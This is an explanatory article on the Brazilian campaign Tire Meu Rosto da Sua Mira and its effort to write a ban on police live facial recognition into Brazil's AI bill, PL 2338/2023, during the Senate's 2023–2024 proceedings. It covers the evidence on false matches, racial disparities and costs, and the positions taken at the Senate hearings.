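# Tire Meu Rosto da Sua Mira and Brazil's AI bill in the Senate, 2023–2024: the push to ban facial recognition in policing

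## The campaign, the bill and the Senate commission

Tire Meu Rosto da Sua Mira ("Get My Face Out of Your Sights") is a Brazilian campaign to ban facial recognition in policing, which Brazilians usually call public security. It grew out of Coalizão Direitos na Rede (the Rights in Network Coalition), a network of more than 50 digital-rights and academic organisations. In 2023 and 2024 the campaign, the coalition and a few criminal-justice allies pressed the Senate to write the ban into PL 2338/2023, Brazil's general bill on artificial intelligence. The version the Senate passed on 10 December 2024 prohibits the live identification of people in public places, with exceptions for police and criminal-justice work. The dispute then moved to the lower house, the Chamber of Deputies.

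Brazilian police forces were already using facial recognition widely. In December 2023 the news outlet Brasil de Fato (2023) reported that the research centre CESeC had counted about 200 such projects in public security. CESeC's coordinator, Pablo Nunes, counted 442 projects and 87 million people potentially under surveillance in *Sistemas de IA no serviço público e em infraestruturas críticas*, slides that the Chamber of Deputies published in 2025. CESeC signed the campaign's open letter, so both counts come from a supporter of the ban.

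### How live facial recognition works

Cameras in a street or a station film everyone who passes. Software picks out each face, maps its features and compares them with a watch list, a database of people the police are looking for. The software scores how alike the two faces are. If the score exceeds a threshold the operators have set, the police receive an alert and officers stop the person. Horrara Moreira (2022) describes this sequence in *Miniguia para juristas sobre o uso de tecnologias de reconhecimento facial*, a guide for lawyers that the coalition published, and stresses that the cameras capture people whether or not the police have any interest in them.

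An alert therefore indicates a resemblance, and the operators decide how close it must be. A low threshold catches more wanted people but also produces more false positives, matches that wrongly identify a passer-by as someone on the list. False positives also increase with the size of the crowd. A system that wrongly matched one face in a thousand would raise about 100 false alerts in a crowd of 100,000. Moreira describes a case from Rio de Janeiro in 2019, in which the software gave a probability of more than 70% that a woman sitting on a pavement was a fugitive, who was in fact already in prison. Police took the woman on the pavement to the station and let her go only after relatives had brought her identity document.

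Legislators call this remote biometric identification, which means identifying someone from a distance by matching their face or another bodily trait against a database. It differs from authentication, in which a phone or an airport gate compares a person's face only with the record of who they claim to be. Moreira warns that Brazilians confuse it with photographic recognition, an older police practice in which a victim looks through an album of suspects. That practice also has a long record of wrongful accusations, and some people see automatic matching as the solution.

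### The campaign and its allies

Coalizão Direitos na Rede is the older body, formed in July 2016 according to the consumer-protection institute Idec, a founding member. Idec describes it as an independent network whose members work horizontally. The coalition's *Rights in Network Coalition’s Declaration* committed the founders to universal internet access, net neutrality, freedom of expression and the protection of personal data. Many of the organisations had experience dealing with Congress. Writing in February 2023 to Flávio Dino, then minister of justice and public security, Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2023) said it had 52 members and that they had helped shape the Marco Civil da Internet, which sets out rights and duties online, and the LGPD, the general data protection law.

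Moreira, a lawyer and researcher who became the campaign's coordinator, told Brasil de Fato that members of this network had concluded that facial recognition could not be used safely in Brazil and that they should publicly support a ban. They then launched the campaign in June 2022 at the Fórum da Internet no Brasil, a national meeting on internet policy. The forum took place in Natal, in the north-east, from 31 May to 3 June, according to minutes of the Internet Steering Committee, CGI.br (2022).

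The campaign and the coalition are hard to separate. The coalition published the campaign's guide for lawyers, and its executive secretary sent the campaign's founding text, Coalizão Direitos na Rede's *Carta aberta pelo banimento total do uso das tecnologias digitais* (2022), to the Senate less than three weeks after the forum. The coalition signed the letter, as did members such as Idec. But the campaign also drew in groups with little stake in internet policy as such, whose members spend much of their time in the streets and stations where the cameras are. These signatories included associations of street vendors in Recife, an association of sex workers in Pernambuco, and the São Paulo branch of Movimento Passe Livre, which campaigns for free public transport.

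Two other Brazilian campaigns, #SaiDaMinhaCara ("Get Out of My Face") and Sem Câmera na Minha Cara ("No Camera in My Face"), called for a ban at around the same time. For the article *Para quais rostos as câmeras apontam?*, researchers interviewed members of all three campaigns and found that they talked to one another regularly and used many of the same methods. The researchers also found that mobilising mainly online was a weakness, because some of the people most exposed to surveillance in public places are not constantly online.

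In the Senate the campaign and the coalition acted with a smaller group. On 9 May 2024 they sent the senator in charge of the bill a joint submission, Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2024), with four further signatories:

- Rede de Justiça Criminal (the Criminal Justice Network);
- IBCCRIM, the Brazilian Institute of Criminal Sciences;
- Complexos;
- EDHIA, a research group on ethics, human rights and AI at the national school of the federal public defenders' office, whose lawyers represent people who cannot pay for counsel.

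The involvement of IBCCRIM and the defenders' research group widened the argument from data protection to criminal procedure. Defence lawyers see a false positive as a possible wrongful arrest as well as a breach of privacy.

### From the jurists' draft to PL 2338/2023

Before the AI bill, Brazil had a data protection law, the LGPD, but it largely excluded policing. As Moreira explains, the LGPD classes facial measurements as sensitive data, which need stronger protection, but leaves data processed solely for public security to a separate statute. Congress had not passed that statute. Moreira told Brasil de Fato in late 2023 that no Brazilian legislation authorised the state to use facial recognition. Police forces used it anyway, and a general AI law could settle nationwide whether they were allowed to.

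That law started with a panel of legal experts. On 17 February 2022 Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, created a commission of jurists to draft a text that could replace three earlier AI bills, from 2019, 2020 and 2021. Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge of the Superior Court of Justice, chaired it. In the Senado Federal's *Discurso Comissão de Juristas* (2022), he named Laura Schertel Mendes, a law professor, as rapporteur, the member who drafts the report, and listed Bruno Bioni among the other jurists. Bioni is co-director of Data Privacy Brasil, a research organisation that signed the campaign's open letter, so at least one supporter of the ban had a colleague among the many jurists who wrote the first draft. Data Privacy Brasil's *The Artificial Intelligence legislation in Brazil* (2024) counts Bioni's work on the commission as the organisation's own contribution to the text.

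The jurists presented their final report on 6 December 2022, at their eleventh meeting, and the Senado Federal (2022) recorded the end of their work two days later. The report and its annexes fill more than 900 pages of the Senate's gazette. Pacheco turned the draft into a new bill, PL 2338/2023, and filed it under his own name on 3 May 2023.

Pacheco's bill then made no progress for more than three months. On 15 August 2023 the Senate approved another request from Pacheco and set up a temporary internal commission on artificial intelligence (CTIA, in its Portuguese initials) to examine the bills connected with the jurists' report. The commission's work plan, the Senado Federal's *Proposta Plano de Trabalho*, gave it 120 days. At the first meeting, on 16 August, the members elected Carlos Viana chair and Marcos Pontes vice-chair. Eduardo Gomes, a senator for Tocantins from the right-wing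 Partido Liberal, became rapporteur, according to the Senado Federal's *Resultado da 1ª Reunião da CTIA* (2023). The Senate presidency referred Pacheco's bill to the commission on the same day, and the commission formally assigned it to Gomes on 23 August.

The AI working group of Coalizão Direitos na Rede welcomed the creation of the commission, with reservations. Cynthia Picolo, head of the public-policy laboratory LAPIN, spoke for the group in the coalition's newsletter, *Fala, CDR!* (2023). She wanted more public debate than the October hearings had allowed, and asked that civil society have a say when senators amended the text.

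### Excessive risk and high risk

The bill sorts uses of AI by the harm they can do, an approach its drafters took partly from the European Union's AI Act. It prohibits uses that it classes as excessive risk. In the version before the commission in April 2024, which Coalizão Direitos na Rede and the other signatories reproduced in their submission, these included systems that use subliminal techniques to lead people into dangerous behaviour, systems that help produce child sexual abuse material, and certain forms of social scoring by the state. In those forms of scoring, an authority ranks people by their conduct or personality and gives or withholds services accordingly.

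High-risk uses remain lawful but carry extra duties, such as assessing the system's likely impact on people's rights. Pacheco's original bill listed many of them, including software that screens job applicants, rates borrowers, decides school admissions, helps doctors diagnose patients or helps judges establish facts.

This classification mattered to the campaign because police forces could keep using live facial recognition, with added paperwork, if it counted as a high risk, but would have to stop if it counted as an excessive risk. The drafters could also place it under excessive risk and list exceptions in which the police could still use it. An exception broad enough to cover everyday police work would undo most of the ban, so the groups came to argue over the exceptions line by line as the drafts changed.

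### The rapporteur's text and the path to the vote

In the Brazilian Senate, a rapporteur studies a bill and the amendments other senators propose, then recommends which amendments to accept. The rapporteur may also propose a substitute, which is a full redraft of the bill. If the senators adopt it, it replaces the original text, and any rival bills under examination at the same time are dropped. The jurists had written their draft as a substitute for three older bills, and Gomes now wrote a substitute for the bill that came out of that draft.

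This made Gomes, the rapporteur, the main person to persuade. Groups outside the Senate could write to him directly, or find a senator to propose an amendment and hope that Gomes would accept it. By the time the commission voted, senators had submitted nearly 200 amendments; Gomes accepted 27 in full and almost 60 in part. Finally, when the bill reached the floor, a party could ask the whole Senate to vote separately on a single amendment.

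Gomes showed the commission a preliminary substitute on 24 April 2024, the version to which the joint submission of May responded. The main formal steps, according to the Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023), the official record of the bill's passage, were these:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 3 May 2023 | Pacheco files the bill |
| 16 August 2023 | The Senate's presidency refers it to the commission |
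| 23 August 2023 | The commission assigns it to Gomes |
| 17 October to 1 November 2023 | The commission holds ten public hearings |
| 7 June 2024 | Gomes delivers a first formal report, with a substitute text |
| 18 June 2024 | Gomes delivers a new report; senators ask for time to study it |
| 1 to 3 July 2024 | The commission holds three more hearings |
| 4 July 2024 | Gomes reads out a revised version |
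| 9 July 2024 | The commission postpones its vote |
| 28 November 2024 | Gomes reads out a further revision |
| 3 December 2024 | Gomes revises the text again; the commission puts off its meeting |
| 5 December 2024 | Gomes submits the last revision and the commission approves it |
| 10 December 2024 | The full Senate approves the substitute text |

The commission had 120 days for the task but took almost sixteen months, nearly five of them after the postponement of July 2024. Viana announced that the commission would not vote until it had clarified the text point by point, and he wanted to wait until after the October municipal elections, as reported in Congresso em Foco's *Presidente de comissão quer empurrar regulamentação de inteligência artificial* (2024).

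The bill moved faster once the commission approved the text on 5 December. The commission asked for urgent treatment, and the full Senate granted it the same day. Senators proposed 45 more amendments before the floor vote on 10 December. They withdrew 14, and Gomes recommended rejecting the other 31. The parties also withdrew all their requests for separate votes, so the Senate voted once on the substitute as a whole, with one adjustment to the wording of an article.

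Both the commission and the full Senate voted symbolically, meaning that the chair declared the result without a roll call. On the floor, four senators recorded their opposition: Cleitinho, Eduardo Girão, Hamilton Mourão and Magno Malta. The vote doesn't show how many of the others would have supported a ban without exceptions, because the Senate never voted on that separately. Seven other AI bills considered together with PL 2338/2023 lapsed, and on 17 March 2025 the Senate formally sent the approved text to the Chamber of Deputies.

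## The ban they asked for and the reasons they gave

Coalizão Direitos na Rede e-mailed the campaign's open letter to the commission of jurists on the night of 20 June 2022 and copied in the national data protection authority, ANPD. The letter bears the date 8 March 2022 and the names of 46 organisations and more than 100 individuals. International organisations such as Access Now and the Tor Project signed it, as did the feminist institute SOS Corpo. The signatories wanted:

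- a ban on facial recognition in public security at every level of government, including systems that public bodies contract from private companies;
- an end to existing projects, and redress for people whose rights those projects had violated;
- impact reports giving the spending, stops, arrests and error rates of each project;
- a refusal by companies to supply the technology for policing, and by banks and development agencies to fund it;
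- support for the ban from public defenders, prosecutors and ANPD, in court if necessary.

The signatories explicitly rejected a moratorium, under which police could resume scanning once engineers had reduced the errors or Congress had passed safeguards. They believed that no technical or legal protection could remove the danger entirely.

### Why a court order would not be enough

Because the cameras capture everyone, the signatories concluded that police who scan a crowd treat everyone in it as guilty on principle, contrary to the constitutional presumption of innocence. A technical note from IP.rec, a Recife institute that signed the letter, adds that such surveillance can reverse the burden of proof, so that the person being watched has to show their innocence (Fernandes, Branco et al., *Revelando rostos, ocultando sujeitos*).

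The groups opposed even narrow exceptions because the cameras would still scan everyone who passed. The draft that Eduardo Gomes presented in April 2024 required a judge's authorisation before police could use live identification in a criminal investigation. For crimes in progress, it allowed live identification only if the maximum sentence exceeded two years. These conditions limited whom the police could look for, but Coalizão Direitos na Rede and its co-signatories wrote in their joint submission of May 2024 that none of the exceptions would spare the people moving through a monitored space.

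The groups object to the scale of the surveillance, because cameras can follow people wherever they go, at any hour, without their knowledge. An officer holding a wanted poster also looks at every passer-by, but can't track them all in this way. Moreira gives the example of Davi, an administrative assistant in Salvador, the capital of Bahia. In 2021 the system misidentified him on the metro, and police followed him for 15 stations before stopping him at a bus stop. The argument about scale is stronger as a claim about privacy than about the presumption of innocence, which in its strict sense governs how the state treats people it accuses.

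More accurate software wouldn't satisfy the signatories either. They wrote that if engineers made it work equally well on Black or transgender people, the authorities could track those groups more easily, and a government could use it to persecute them. This argument for a ban doesn't depend on error statistics, but the evidence on errors matters a great deal to people who reject the argument and may prefer better software and stricter rules.

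The signatories also feared that people would avoid protests or censor themselves if they thought the police could identify them. ARTIGO 19 (2023), a signatory and the Brazilian branch of a free-expression organisation, called this effect certain. Moreira's guide cites a secret dossier on anti-fascist police officers and teachers, which the justice ministry compiled and the Supreme Court ruled unconstitutional. The dossier gives Brazilians a reason to fear official lists of opponents. But neither the letter nor the 2024 submission includes measurements of how cameras have affected protest in Brazil.

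### How often the systems are wrong

The joint submission cited wrongful stops in Bahia and Sergipe. Moreira recounts that in Salvador in 2020 the cameras matched a disabled man of 25 to a robbery suspect, and his mother said an officer approached with a gun to his head. In April 2024 military police in Aracaju, the capital of Sergipe, took João Antônio Trindade Bastos, a Black personal trainer, out of the stands during the state football final. They searched him roughly and made him prove his identity before telling him that the system had confused him with a fugitive. Alex Rodrigues (2025), a reporter for Agência Brasil, describes how Bastos complained on social media and the state government suspended police use of the technology. INCLO (2025), an international network of civil-liberties organisations, reports that police at a festival in Aracaju stopped an innocent Black woman three times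 that year, and that she wet herself from fear during one of the stops.

Cases like these show what a false positive can do to someone, but not how common false positives are. CESeC found 24 errors between 2019 and April 2025, few compared with the thousands of arrests police now report. The true number is unknown. Pablo Nunes of CESeC told Brasil de Fato (2022) that the police forces his team had asked kept no count of correct and incorrect matches.

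A few partial counts exist. One of the most recent comes from the news agency AFP, which analysed official reports on São Paulo's city-wide system, Smart Sampa, for eNCA's *Sao Paulo AI policing nabs criminals, and a few innocents*. The counts look wildly inconsistent, mostly because they measure different things:

| Place and period | What was counted | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feira de Santana, Bahia, street festival, 2019 | 903 alerts, from 1.3 million faces | 18 warrants served, 15 arrests | Brasil de Fato |
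| Maracanã stadium, Rio de Janeiro, one operation in 2019 | 11 people detained | 7 errors | Moreira |
| Rio's military police, from 31 December 2023 | Police stops | 9% to 10% false positives | Brasil de Fato |
| São Paulo, first year of Smart Sampa | People arrested as fugitives | More than 8% released because of errors | eNCA |

In Feira de Santana the software raised about one alert for every 1,400 faces, and nearly all the alerts led to neither a warrant nor an arrest. Some of those alerts may still have been correct, since officers may have lost people in the crowd. Moreira attributes the same 903 alerts to the state of Bahia in 2019 and says that 3.6% led to arrest warrants. That percentage matches the 18 warrants and 15 arrests added together, so it may count some people twice.

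Major Agdan Fernandes of the military police gave Rio's rate at a hearing in the state assembly in 2024. It means that about one stop in ten was a mistake. The software would wrongly match a far smaller share of passers-by. The force had made 330 arrests by then, so if every correct match led to an arrest, officers had stopped about 35 people by mistake. One person they misidentified was Daiane de Souza Melo, the official responsible for racial equality in Nova Iguaçu, while she was attending a state conference on racial equality. Fernandes said that police procedures limited the harm from such errors, and the force proposed a rule against arresting anyone on a facial match alone.

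In São Paulo, at least 59 of the releases were due to mistaken identity and at least 141 to outdated warrants. More accurate face matching would not have prevented the detentions over outdated warrants. City officials blamed the courts for those warrants, but that made little difference to the people police handcuffed.

*Mapeando a Vigilância Biométrica*, a study published in May 2025 by CESeC and the federal public defenders' office, gives the highest recent estimate. According to Rodrigues, it reports that more than half of the police stops prompted by facial recognition in Brazil led to a wrong identification. This is similar to the Maracanã result but far above the rates from Rio and São Paulo. Rodrigues doesn't specify which stops the estimate covers, so it is weak evidence about the systems now in use.

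### What the figure of 90% shows

A much-quoted statistic on race comes from Rede de Observatórios da Segurança, a research network that monitored four states in 2019. It counted 151 people whom police had arrested using facial recognition. Alex Hercog and Paulo Victor Melo of Intervozes, another signatory of the letter, wrote in Brasil de Fato that 90.5% were Black. That percentage covers only the cases where the researchers had information on the person's race or pictures of them. Hercog and Melo date the arrests to between March and October, but another Brasil de Fato article gives June to October. The second article places 51.7% of the arrests in Bahia and 37.1% in Rio.

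CESeC later raised the count for 2019 to 184 arrests, and the share of those arrested who were Black remained above 90%, according to Rápido no Ar's *Reconhecimento facial está presente em todos os estados do Brasil*. CESeC found 509 arrests for 2019 to 2022, and Nunes said the real total was much higher.

These figures count arrests, and many of those arrested may well have been the people police wanted, so the figures can't show that the software makes more mistakes with Black faces. They also can't show that Black people make up a larger share of arrests when police use cameras. That would take a comparison group, such as the people on the watch lists, the crowds in front of the cameras, or the people the same forces arrested by other means. Bahia, where police made more than half the arrests, has a large Black majority. Nunes told Brasil de Fato that 63% of the people police stop in the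 city of Rio are Black, but stops in one city are a poor comparison for arrests in four states.

The counts show who bears the consequences of the technology, and Nunes's argument relies largely on that. He pointed to two problems that even a perfectly accurate system could reproduce: police put cameras in places such as Copacabana, from which the authorities have long tried to keep young Black men, and many police stops are violent.

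The groups rely mainly on foreign tests for evidence that the software itself is biased. CESeC and the public defenders cite research that found error rates in some cases 10 to 100 times higher for Black, Indigenous and Asian people than for white people. Brazilian police records can't confirm or refute this. Major Fernandes said his force had no figures on the race of the people it had misidentified, because race is self-declared. eNCA reports that the official data in São Paulo omit the race of more than half of the people jailed after the system flagged them.

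### Cost and results

Moreira writes that Bahia spent R$665 million on facial recognition in 2021. Biometric Update's *Brazil’s Bahia State contracts $131M facial recognition system to tackle criminality* describes the same sum as the amount the governor authorised for a system in Salvador and 77 other cities, so the figure appears to be the value of a contract, not one year's spending. The joint submission used CESeC's comparisons to show that the money could have paid for 1,500 ambulances, 300 emergency clinics, or more than 32 years of running a referral hospital. These comparisons convey the scale of the spending, but the case against it also depends on what the cameras achieved.

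The 2025 study by CESeC and the public defenders gives a much lower national figure of at least R$160 million in public investment. It surveyed the governments of Brazil's 26 states and the Federal District between July and December 2024 and based the figure on the 23 replies it received. Bahia replied, yet its contract alone was worth four times as much, so the two sums can't measure the same thing.

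The study also counts 376 active projects and almost 83 million people potentially under surveillance. According to the *Metodologia de monitoramento* of Panóptico, CESeC's monitoring project, active projects include those still out to tender, and the population estimate includes every resident of a municipality where cameras operate in public places.

State and city governments defend the cost by pointing to arrests. Bahia's government said its cameras had led police to 12 wanted people in the first 48 hours of 2025, in a statement carried by Jornal do Sudoeste (*Reconhecimento Facial alcança 12 foragidos nas primeiras 48h de 2025*, 2025). Four were wanted for homicide, five for robbery and three for unpaid child support. São Paulo's officials credit Smart Sampa with the capture of 3,000 fugitives, but almost half were listed under "other" offences, and nearly all of those owed child support.

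*Facial Recognition*, a study in the journal of Goiás state's security department, reports that the technology captures fugitives at 309 times the rate of traditional stops. Much of that gap is to be expected, because an alert sends officers to someone who resembles a wanted person, while in ordinary stops they often aren't looking for a particular fugitive. The study concludes that the technology, the databases and the deployment of officers all still need adjustment.

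None of these totals shows how many of those people the police would have caught anyway. Bruno Pantaleão and Nunes tried to find out in a 2025 study of São Paulo, which Breno de Carvalho Monteiro summarises in *Internet*, a conference volume edited by Pinto, Guerra and colleagues (2025). They used difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in places with a policy to the change in places without it. They found no significant effect on robbery, theft, homicide or the number of arrests between February 2024 and July 2025. The result weakens the city's claim that the cameras work, but the study could have missed a small effect, and Nunes is a prominent supporter of the ban. The city says that robberies fell by nearly 15% in 2025, but that figure alone doesn't show whether the cameras caused the drop. Senators had neither result when they voted in December 2024.

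### Missing persons and the European example

Searches for missing people and crime victims are harder for supporters of a total ban to oppose, because the person may be in danger and an officer who approaches the wrong passer-by is less likely to draw a gun. Gomes's April draft included an exception for such searches. The joint submission's only answer to it is the general objection that the cameras would scan everybody. The open letter argues that restricting the privacy of everyone who uses a public space would be disproportionate to occasional benefits, even proven ones. Legislators who accept that argument also have to accept that some searches will take longer or fail.

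The European Union weighed the same interests but allowed exceptions. In 2021 its two data protection bodies, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, issued a joint opinion calling for a ban on automated recognition of people in publicly accessible spaces. The Brazilian groups cited that opinion in support of a clause without exceptions. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, allows police to use live identification to search for missing people and victims of certain crimes, to prevent terrorist attacks or imminent threats to life, and to locate suspects in listed serious offences.

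The European example therefore weakens the case for a ban without exceptions, but it doesn't support the exceptions in Gomes's draft. The AI Act allows live identification of suspects only for offences with a maximum sentence of at least four years, twice the threshold the Brazilian draft set for crimes in progress. A member state must first pass its own law permitting the practice, and a judge or an independent authority must approve each use, though approval can come shortly afterwards in emergencies. Gomes's draft required a judge's approval only for investigations and criminal proceedings. It also let police use live identification to serve any arrest warrant, and its wording covered warrants for unpaid child support.

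The groups treated the EU's AI Act as a standard when it supported their case. Elsewhere in the submission, they complained that Gomes's draft would leave Brazilians with fewer guarantees than Europeans. But they wanted Brazil to restrict facial recognition more than Europe had, so they had to rely on their own argument about scanning.

### How full the "full ban" was

The campaign called for a *banimento total* (total ban), but the clause it proposed to the Senate in 2024 was narrower. The groups struck every exception from the article in Gomes's draft, leaving a ban on the use of remote biometric identification "in real time" in publicly accessible spaces. In the column beside the clause, they condemned such identification "in real time or not".

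The difference matters because police can record a street and search the footage later. The software then measures the same faces, including those of people with no connection to any crime, and police can still reconstruct where someone went and whom they met. By the groups' reasoning, this is also mass surveillance, but their clause would have left it lawful.

Two of the wrongful accusations in Moreira's guide also seem to fall outside the clause. In 2019 police in the Federal District accused Eduardo Wendel Pereira dos Santos of robbing a bus after comparing recorded footage from the bus with photographs in a database. In 2021 police held José Domingos Leitão, a bricklayer from the state of Piauí, for three days because facial recognition had wrongly matched him to a credit-card fraudster in the Federal District. Police came for him at home, so the match probably did not come from a live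 street camera.

The groups' proposed changes to the high-risk rules widened the gap. They wanted to restore much of the list of high-risk uses from Rodrigo Pacheco's original bill, but left out biometric identification, saying the bill already prohibited it. They also asked Gomes to delete biometric identification from his criteria for high risk, arguing that it was a type of use, not a criterion. The bill would then not have listed delayed identification as either prohibited or high risk, though a regulator could still have classed it as high risk under general criteria, such as the number of people affected. The AI Act, by contrast, lists remote biometric identification as high risk even when it is not live.

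In other respects the clause went further than the open letter, which concerned facial recognition in public security. The clause covered any bodily trait and any user, so it would also have stopped a shopping centre from identifying its visitors in real time. But it prohibited only the use of these systems, while the letter had also asked companies to stop supplying them to the police.

Broader wording already existed. On 21 June 2022, 50 state and municipal legislators introduced bills based on a model from the allied campaign #SaiDaMinhaCara, whose organisers included CESeC and Idec. Brasil de Fato quotes the São Paulo version, which would have barred public authorities from acquiring, possessing or using facial recognition, or any information derived from it. The ban was not limited to real-time identification.

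Some supporters of the ban later proposed safeguards as well. In their 2025 study, CESeC and the public defenders recommended a national law to regulate facial recognition, with independent audits, limits on how long police may store the data, and a judge's approval before investigators use the results. CESeC had earlier signed the 2022 letter, which said that no such safeguards could be enough. In September 2025, Nunes asked the Chamber of Deputies for a general prohibition, but also proposed that any exceptional use require a specific law with strong safeguards.

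## How they put the case to senators

The groups could write to the commission whenever they liked, but to address senators directly they needed a place at its public hearings, where each speaker had ten minutes. The official record lists fourteen hearings: ten in October and November 2023, three in July 2024 and one in September 2024. Members of Coalizão Direitos na Rede spoke against facial recognition at no fewer than three of them:

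- Fernanda Rodrigues, research coordinator of IRIS, an institute that studies the internet and society, on 26 October 2023;
- Tarcízio Silva, a public-policy researcher at the Mozilla Foundation, on 31 October 2023;
- Paula Guedes, a researcher in the coalition's AI working group, on 2 July 2024.

Rodrigues and Guedes both named Tire Meu Rosto da Sua Mira at these hearings, and Guedes presented the campaign's call for a ban as the coalition's own position. Nobody appeared as a representative of the campaign, and its coordinator, Horrara Moreira, did not speak.

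Rodrigues and Guedes thanked Alessandro Vieira, a senator for Sergipe and substitute member of the commission, for putting their names forward. Eduardo Gomes, the rapporteur, had set out seven themes for 2023 in his request for hearings, attached to Senado Federal's *Pauta da 13ª Reunião* (2023). They included regulatory models, elections and the economic effects of AI. Police use of AI was not a separate theme. Gomes grouped criminal justice with cybercrime, and the speakers on that theme spent much of their time on online fraud and deepfakes (realistic fake recordings or images).

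### Rodrigues on racism and policing

The hearing on 26 October covered the main elements of AI regulation, such as risk categories and individual rights. Rodrigues began her testimony, recorded in Senado Federal's *11ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2023), with a question from her doctoral studies about whose lives the law takes into account. She argued that Brazil should decide which technologies make sense in its own circumstances, and that some do so much more harm than good that it should reject them entirely. Her two examples were facial recognition in public spaces, especially for policing, and predictive policing, in which software forecasts crime.

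She started with the police and courts rather than the software. She said racism is built into Brazil's penal system, so legislators have to ask who will bear the consequences of any new tool they give it. She expected senators to reply that Brazil already had laws against discrimination, and she answered that repeating the principle in the AI law would make it a priority for developers of these systems. She also noted that Brazil had ratified the Inter-American Convention against Racism with the force of a constitutional amendment.

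With little time left, she referred senators to the coalition's technical note on the bill. The note, drafted by LAPIN, also called for bans on credit scoring, lethal autonomous weapons and emotion recognition.

The next speaker, Leonardo Parentoni, a law professor at the Federal University of Minas Gerais, thought AI could be useful in many settings even if it was no more accurate than a person. In public security and health, however, he thought the law should require the highest accuracy available. He didn't mention facial recognition, but his rule would have allowed it if the software performed well enough, a solution the campaign had already rejected.

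Marcela Mattiuzzo, who represented Ibrac, an institute for competition and consumer law, had earlier used facial recognition to explain algorithmic bias. She said that developers had trained many systems mainly on pictures of white Western men and that these systems then misidentified Black people. Her testimony shows that people outside the coalition were also concerned about biased software, though she drew no conclusion about a ban.

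Marcos Pontes, the commission's vice-chair, was presiding by the time Rodrigues spoke. He agreed that the law should put people first, but warned that Brazil would end up importing technology if it tried to hold back development at home. He said legislators could regulate how people used AI, but not how it developed. A ban on live identification would regulate use, so his distinction allowed for one. Neither he nor Izalci Lucas, the other senator who commented at length, addressed the proposal.

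Cynthia Picolo, the director of LAPIN, also spoke that day but did not mention facial recognition. She used her ten minutes to discuss AI's environmental impact, working conditions, Indigenous languages and the coordination of regulators. The coalition had many concerns about the bill, and its speakers had very little time to raise them.

### The hearing on criminal justice

The agenda for 31 October listed Pablo Nunes of CESeC among the guests but marked him absent. CESeC had counted both arrests and mistaken stops, so Nunes could have presented Brazilian evidence to an official responsible for public security. Without him, Silva was the only speaker from the coalition, and nobody gave the senators figures on wrongful stops.

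Silva objected to particular uses of AI, above all facial recognition in criminal justice, but took care not to sound hostile to technology. In Senado Federal's *13ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2023), he described himself as an AI enthusiast who had used image-recognition software in the private sector for marketing and managing files. He also reminded Pontes, who was chairing, that they had both contributed to a book on Isaac Asimov.

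He asked the commission to classify facial recognition in public spaces as an unacceptable risk, the European term for what the Brazilian bill calls excessive risk. He said it could erode the rights of the whole population, and included research from Brazil, the United Kingdom and elsewhere in his slides. He also asked for more public participation in assessing the impact of AI systems and in the bodies that would supervise them.

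Silva also answered an argument he had heard at earlier hearings, that Brazil was too different from Europe to copy its rules. He agreed that they differed, but thought Brazil needed stronger protection because violations of human rights and due process were more common there. This gave the coalition a reason to use the European law as a starting point while asking for a stricter ban. His argument didn't show whether a ban would work better than tighter conditions on police use.

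Two officials made the opposing case. Roberta Pimentel, head of data protection at the military prosecution service, argued that the law should be robust but must not obstruct the use of AI in investigations and prosecutions. She said criminals could build their own systems without obeying regulations, so investigators, prosecutors and courts needed effective tools to keep up. She considered two provisions related to predictive policing in Rodrigo Pacheco's bill important to criminal prosecution and suggested that a working group study them.

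Pimentel also described a conflict between data protection and accuracy. Developers need large amounts of good data, and she did not want privacy rules to keep them from training better systems. This is a plausible argument for giving developers access to data, but it doesn't justify police scanning people in the street.

Carlos Sobral, a federal police officer, ran intelligence at the justice ministry's national public security secretariat. He said the one thing he knew for certain was that organised crime would use AI. A purely national law couldn't prevent this, he argued, because people could develop the technology abroad, and the state would need AI to respond. He wanted police use of AI to be audited and controlled, with a record of how officers used each system.

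Most of his examples were of software that helped investigators search large collections of material. It could pick out possible images of child sexual abuse among millions, recognise criminal symbols, or work out where a photograph had been taken. He said a person always checked the result and made the final decision. These are strong examples of useful police technology, but none requires a camera that identifies passers-by, so the Senate could have banned live facial recognition in public places and left them all lawful.

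Sobral, an official who spoke in favor of police use of AI, didn't address facial recognition until his closing remarks, and he was cautious about it. He said it did not yet have a long record of usefulness and that its scope, limits and consequences were still a matter of public debate. He spoke of biometric authentication, not identification, so he may not have been thinking only of street cameras. Silva had already made his closing remarks and couldn't follow this up.

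Rony Vainzof of Fiesp, the São Paulo industry federation, took a third approach. He accepted regulation based on risk, but he wanted each sector to assess its own uses of AI under criteria set by law, rather than have the law specify which uses were risky. Vainzof was talking about business and health care, but if legislators applied the same principle to policing, the institutions that wanted the cameras would help decide how dangerous they were. The campaign needed a prohibition in the law itself that police forces couldn't reinterpret.

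Gomes arrived after Silva had finished and left before Sobral spoke. He told the speakers that recordings of all the hearings were available and asked them to watch one another's presentations. He warned that the commission would listen to everything but could not put everything into the text. He still hoped for a vote by 15 December 2023.

### Guedes backs the June text

By the time the commission resumed its hearings in July 2024, Gomes had written and revised a full substitute. Pontes had asked for five more hearings, but the commission fitted all the guests into three. The first, on 1 July, dealt with the risk categories, on which the ban depended. The official list for that day includes no coalition speaker.

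On 2 July, Guedes replied by video link to some of the previous day's arguments. According to her testimony in Senado Federal's *18ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2024), speakers had dwelt on the benefits of AI, and some had compared the bill's preliminary assessment to censorship. Developers would use this assessment to establish how risky their system was. Guedes said it would only determine which duties applied, and would not stop anyone from developing or using AI.

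She spent much of her speech defending the bill. She said that in the early 1990s businesses had also predicted economic harm from Brazil's consumer protection code, and that people now had safer products. She cited a European Commission study's estimate that only 5% to 15% of AI systems would count as high risk. She also supported her case with a remark Gomes had recently made at a legal forum in Lisbon, that a country that failed to regulate would itself be regulated.

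Guedes said the coalition's working group supported the text of 18 June and urged the commission and then the full Senate to pass it. She praised its rights for people affected by AI, its measures against discrimination and its total ban on autonomous weapons. She also welcomed the return of a list of high-risk uses, specific duties for public bodies, and a supervisory system that included civil society.

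She then made the two criticisms she called most urgent. First, she said the ban on live biometric identification in public places should have no exceptions for public security or criminal justice. She argued that a law meant to combat discrimination could not permit systems that perpetuated it, and added that police facial recognition had achieved little and wasted public money. Second, she said credit scoring should go back on the high-risk list.

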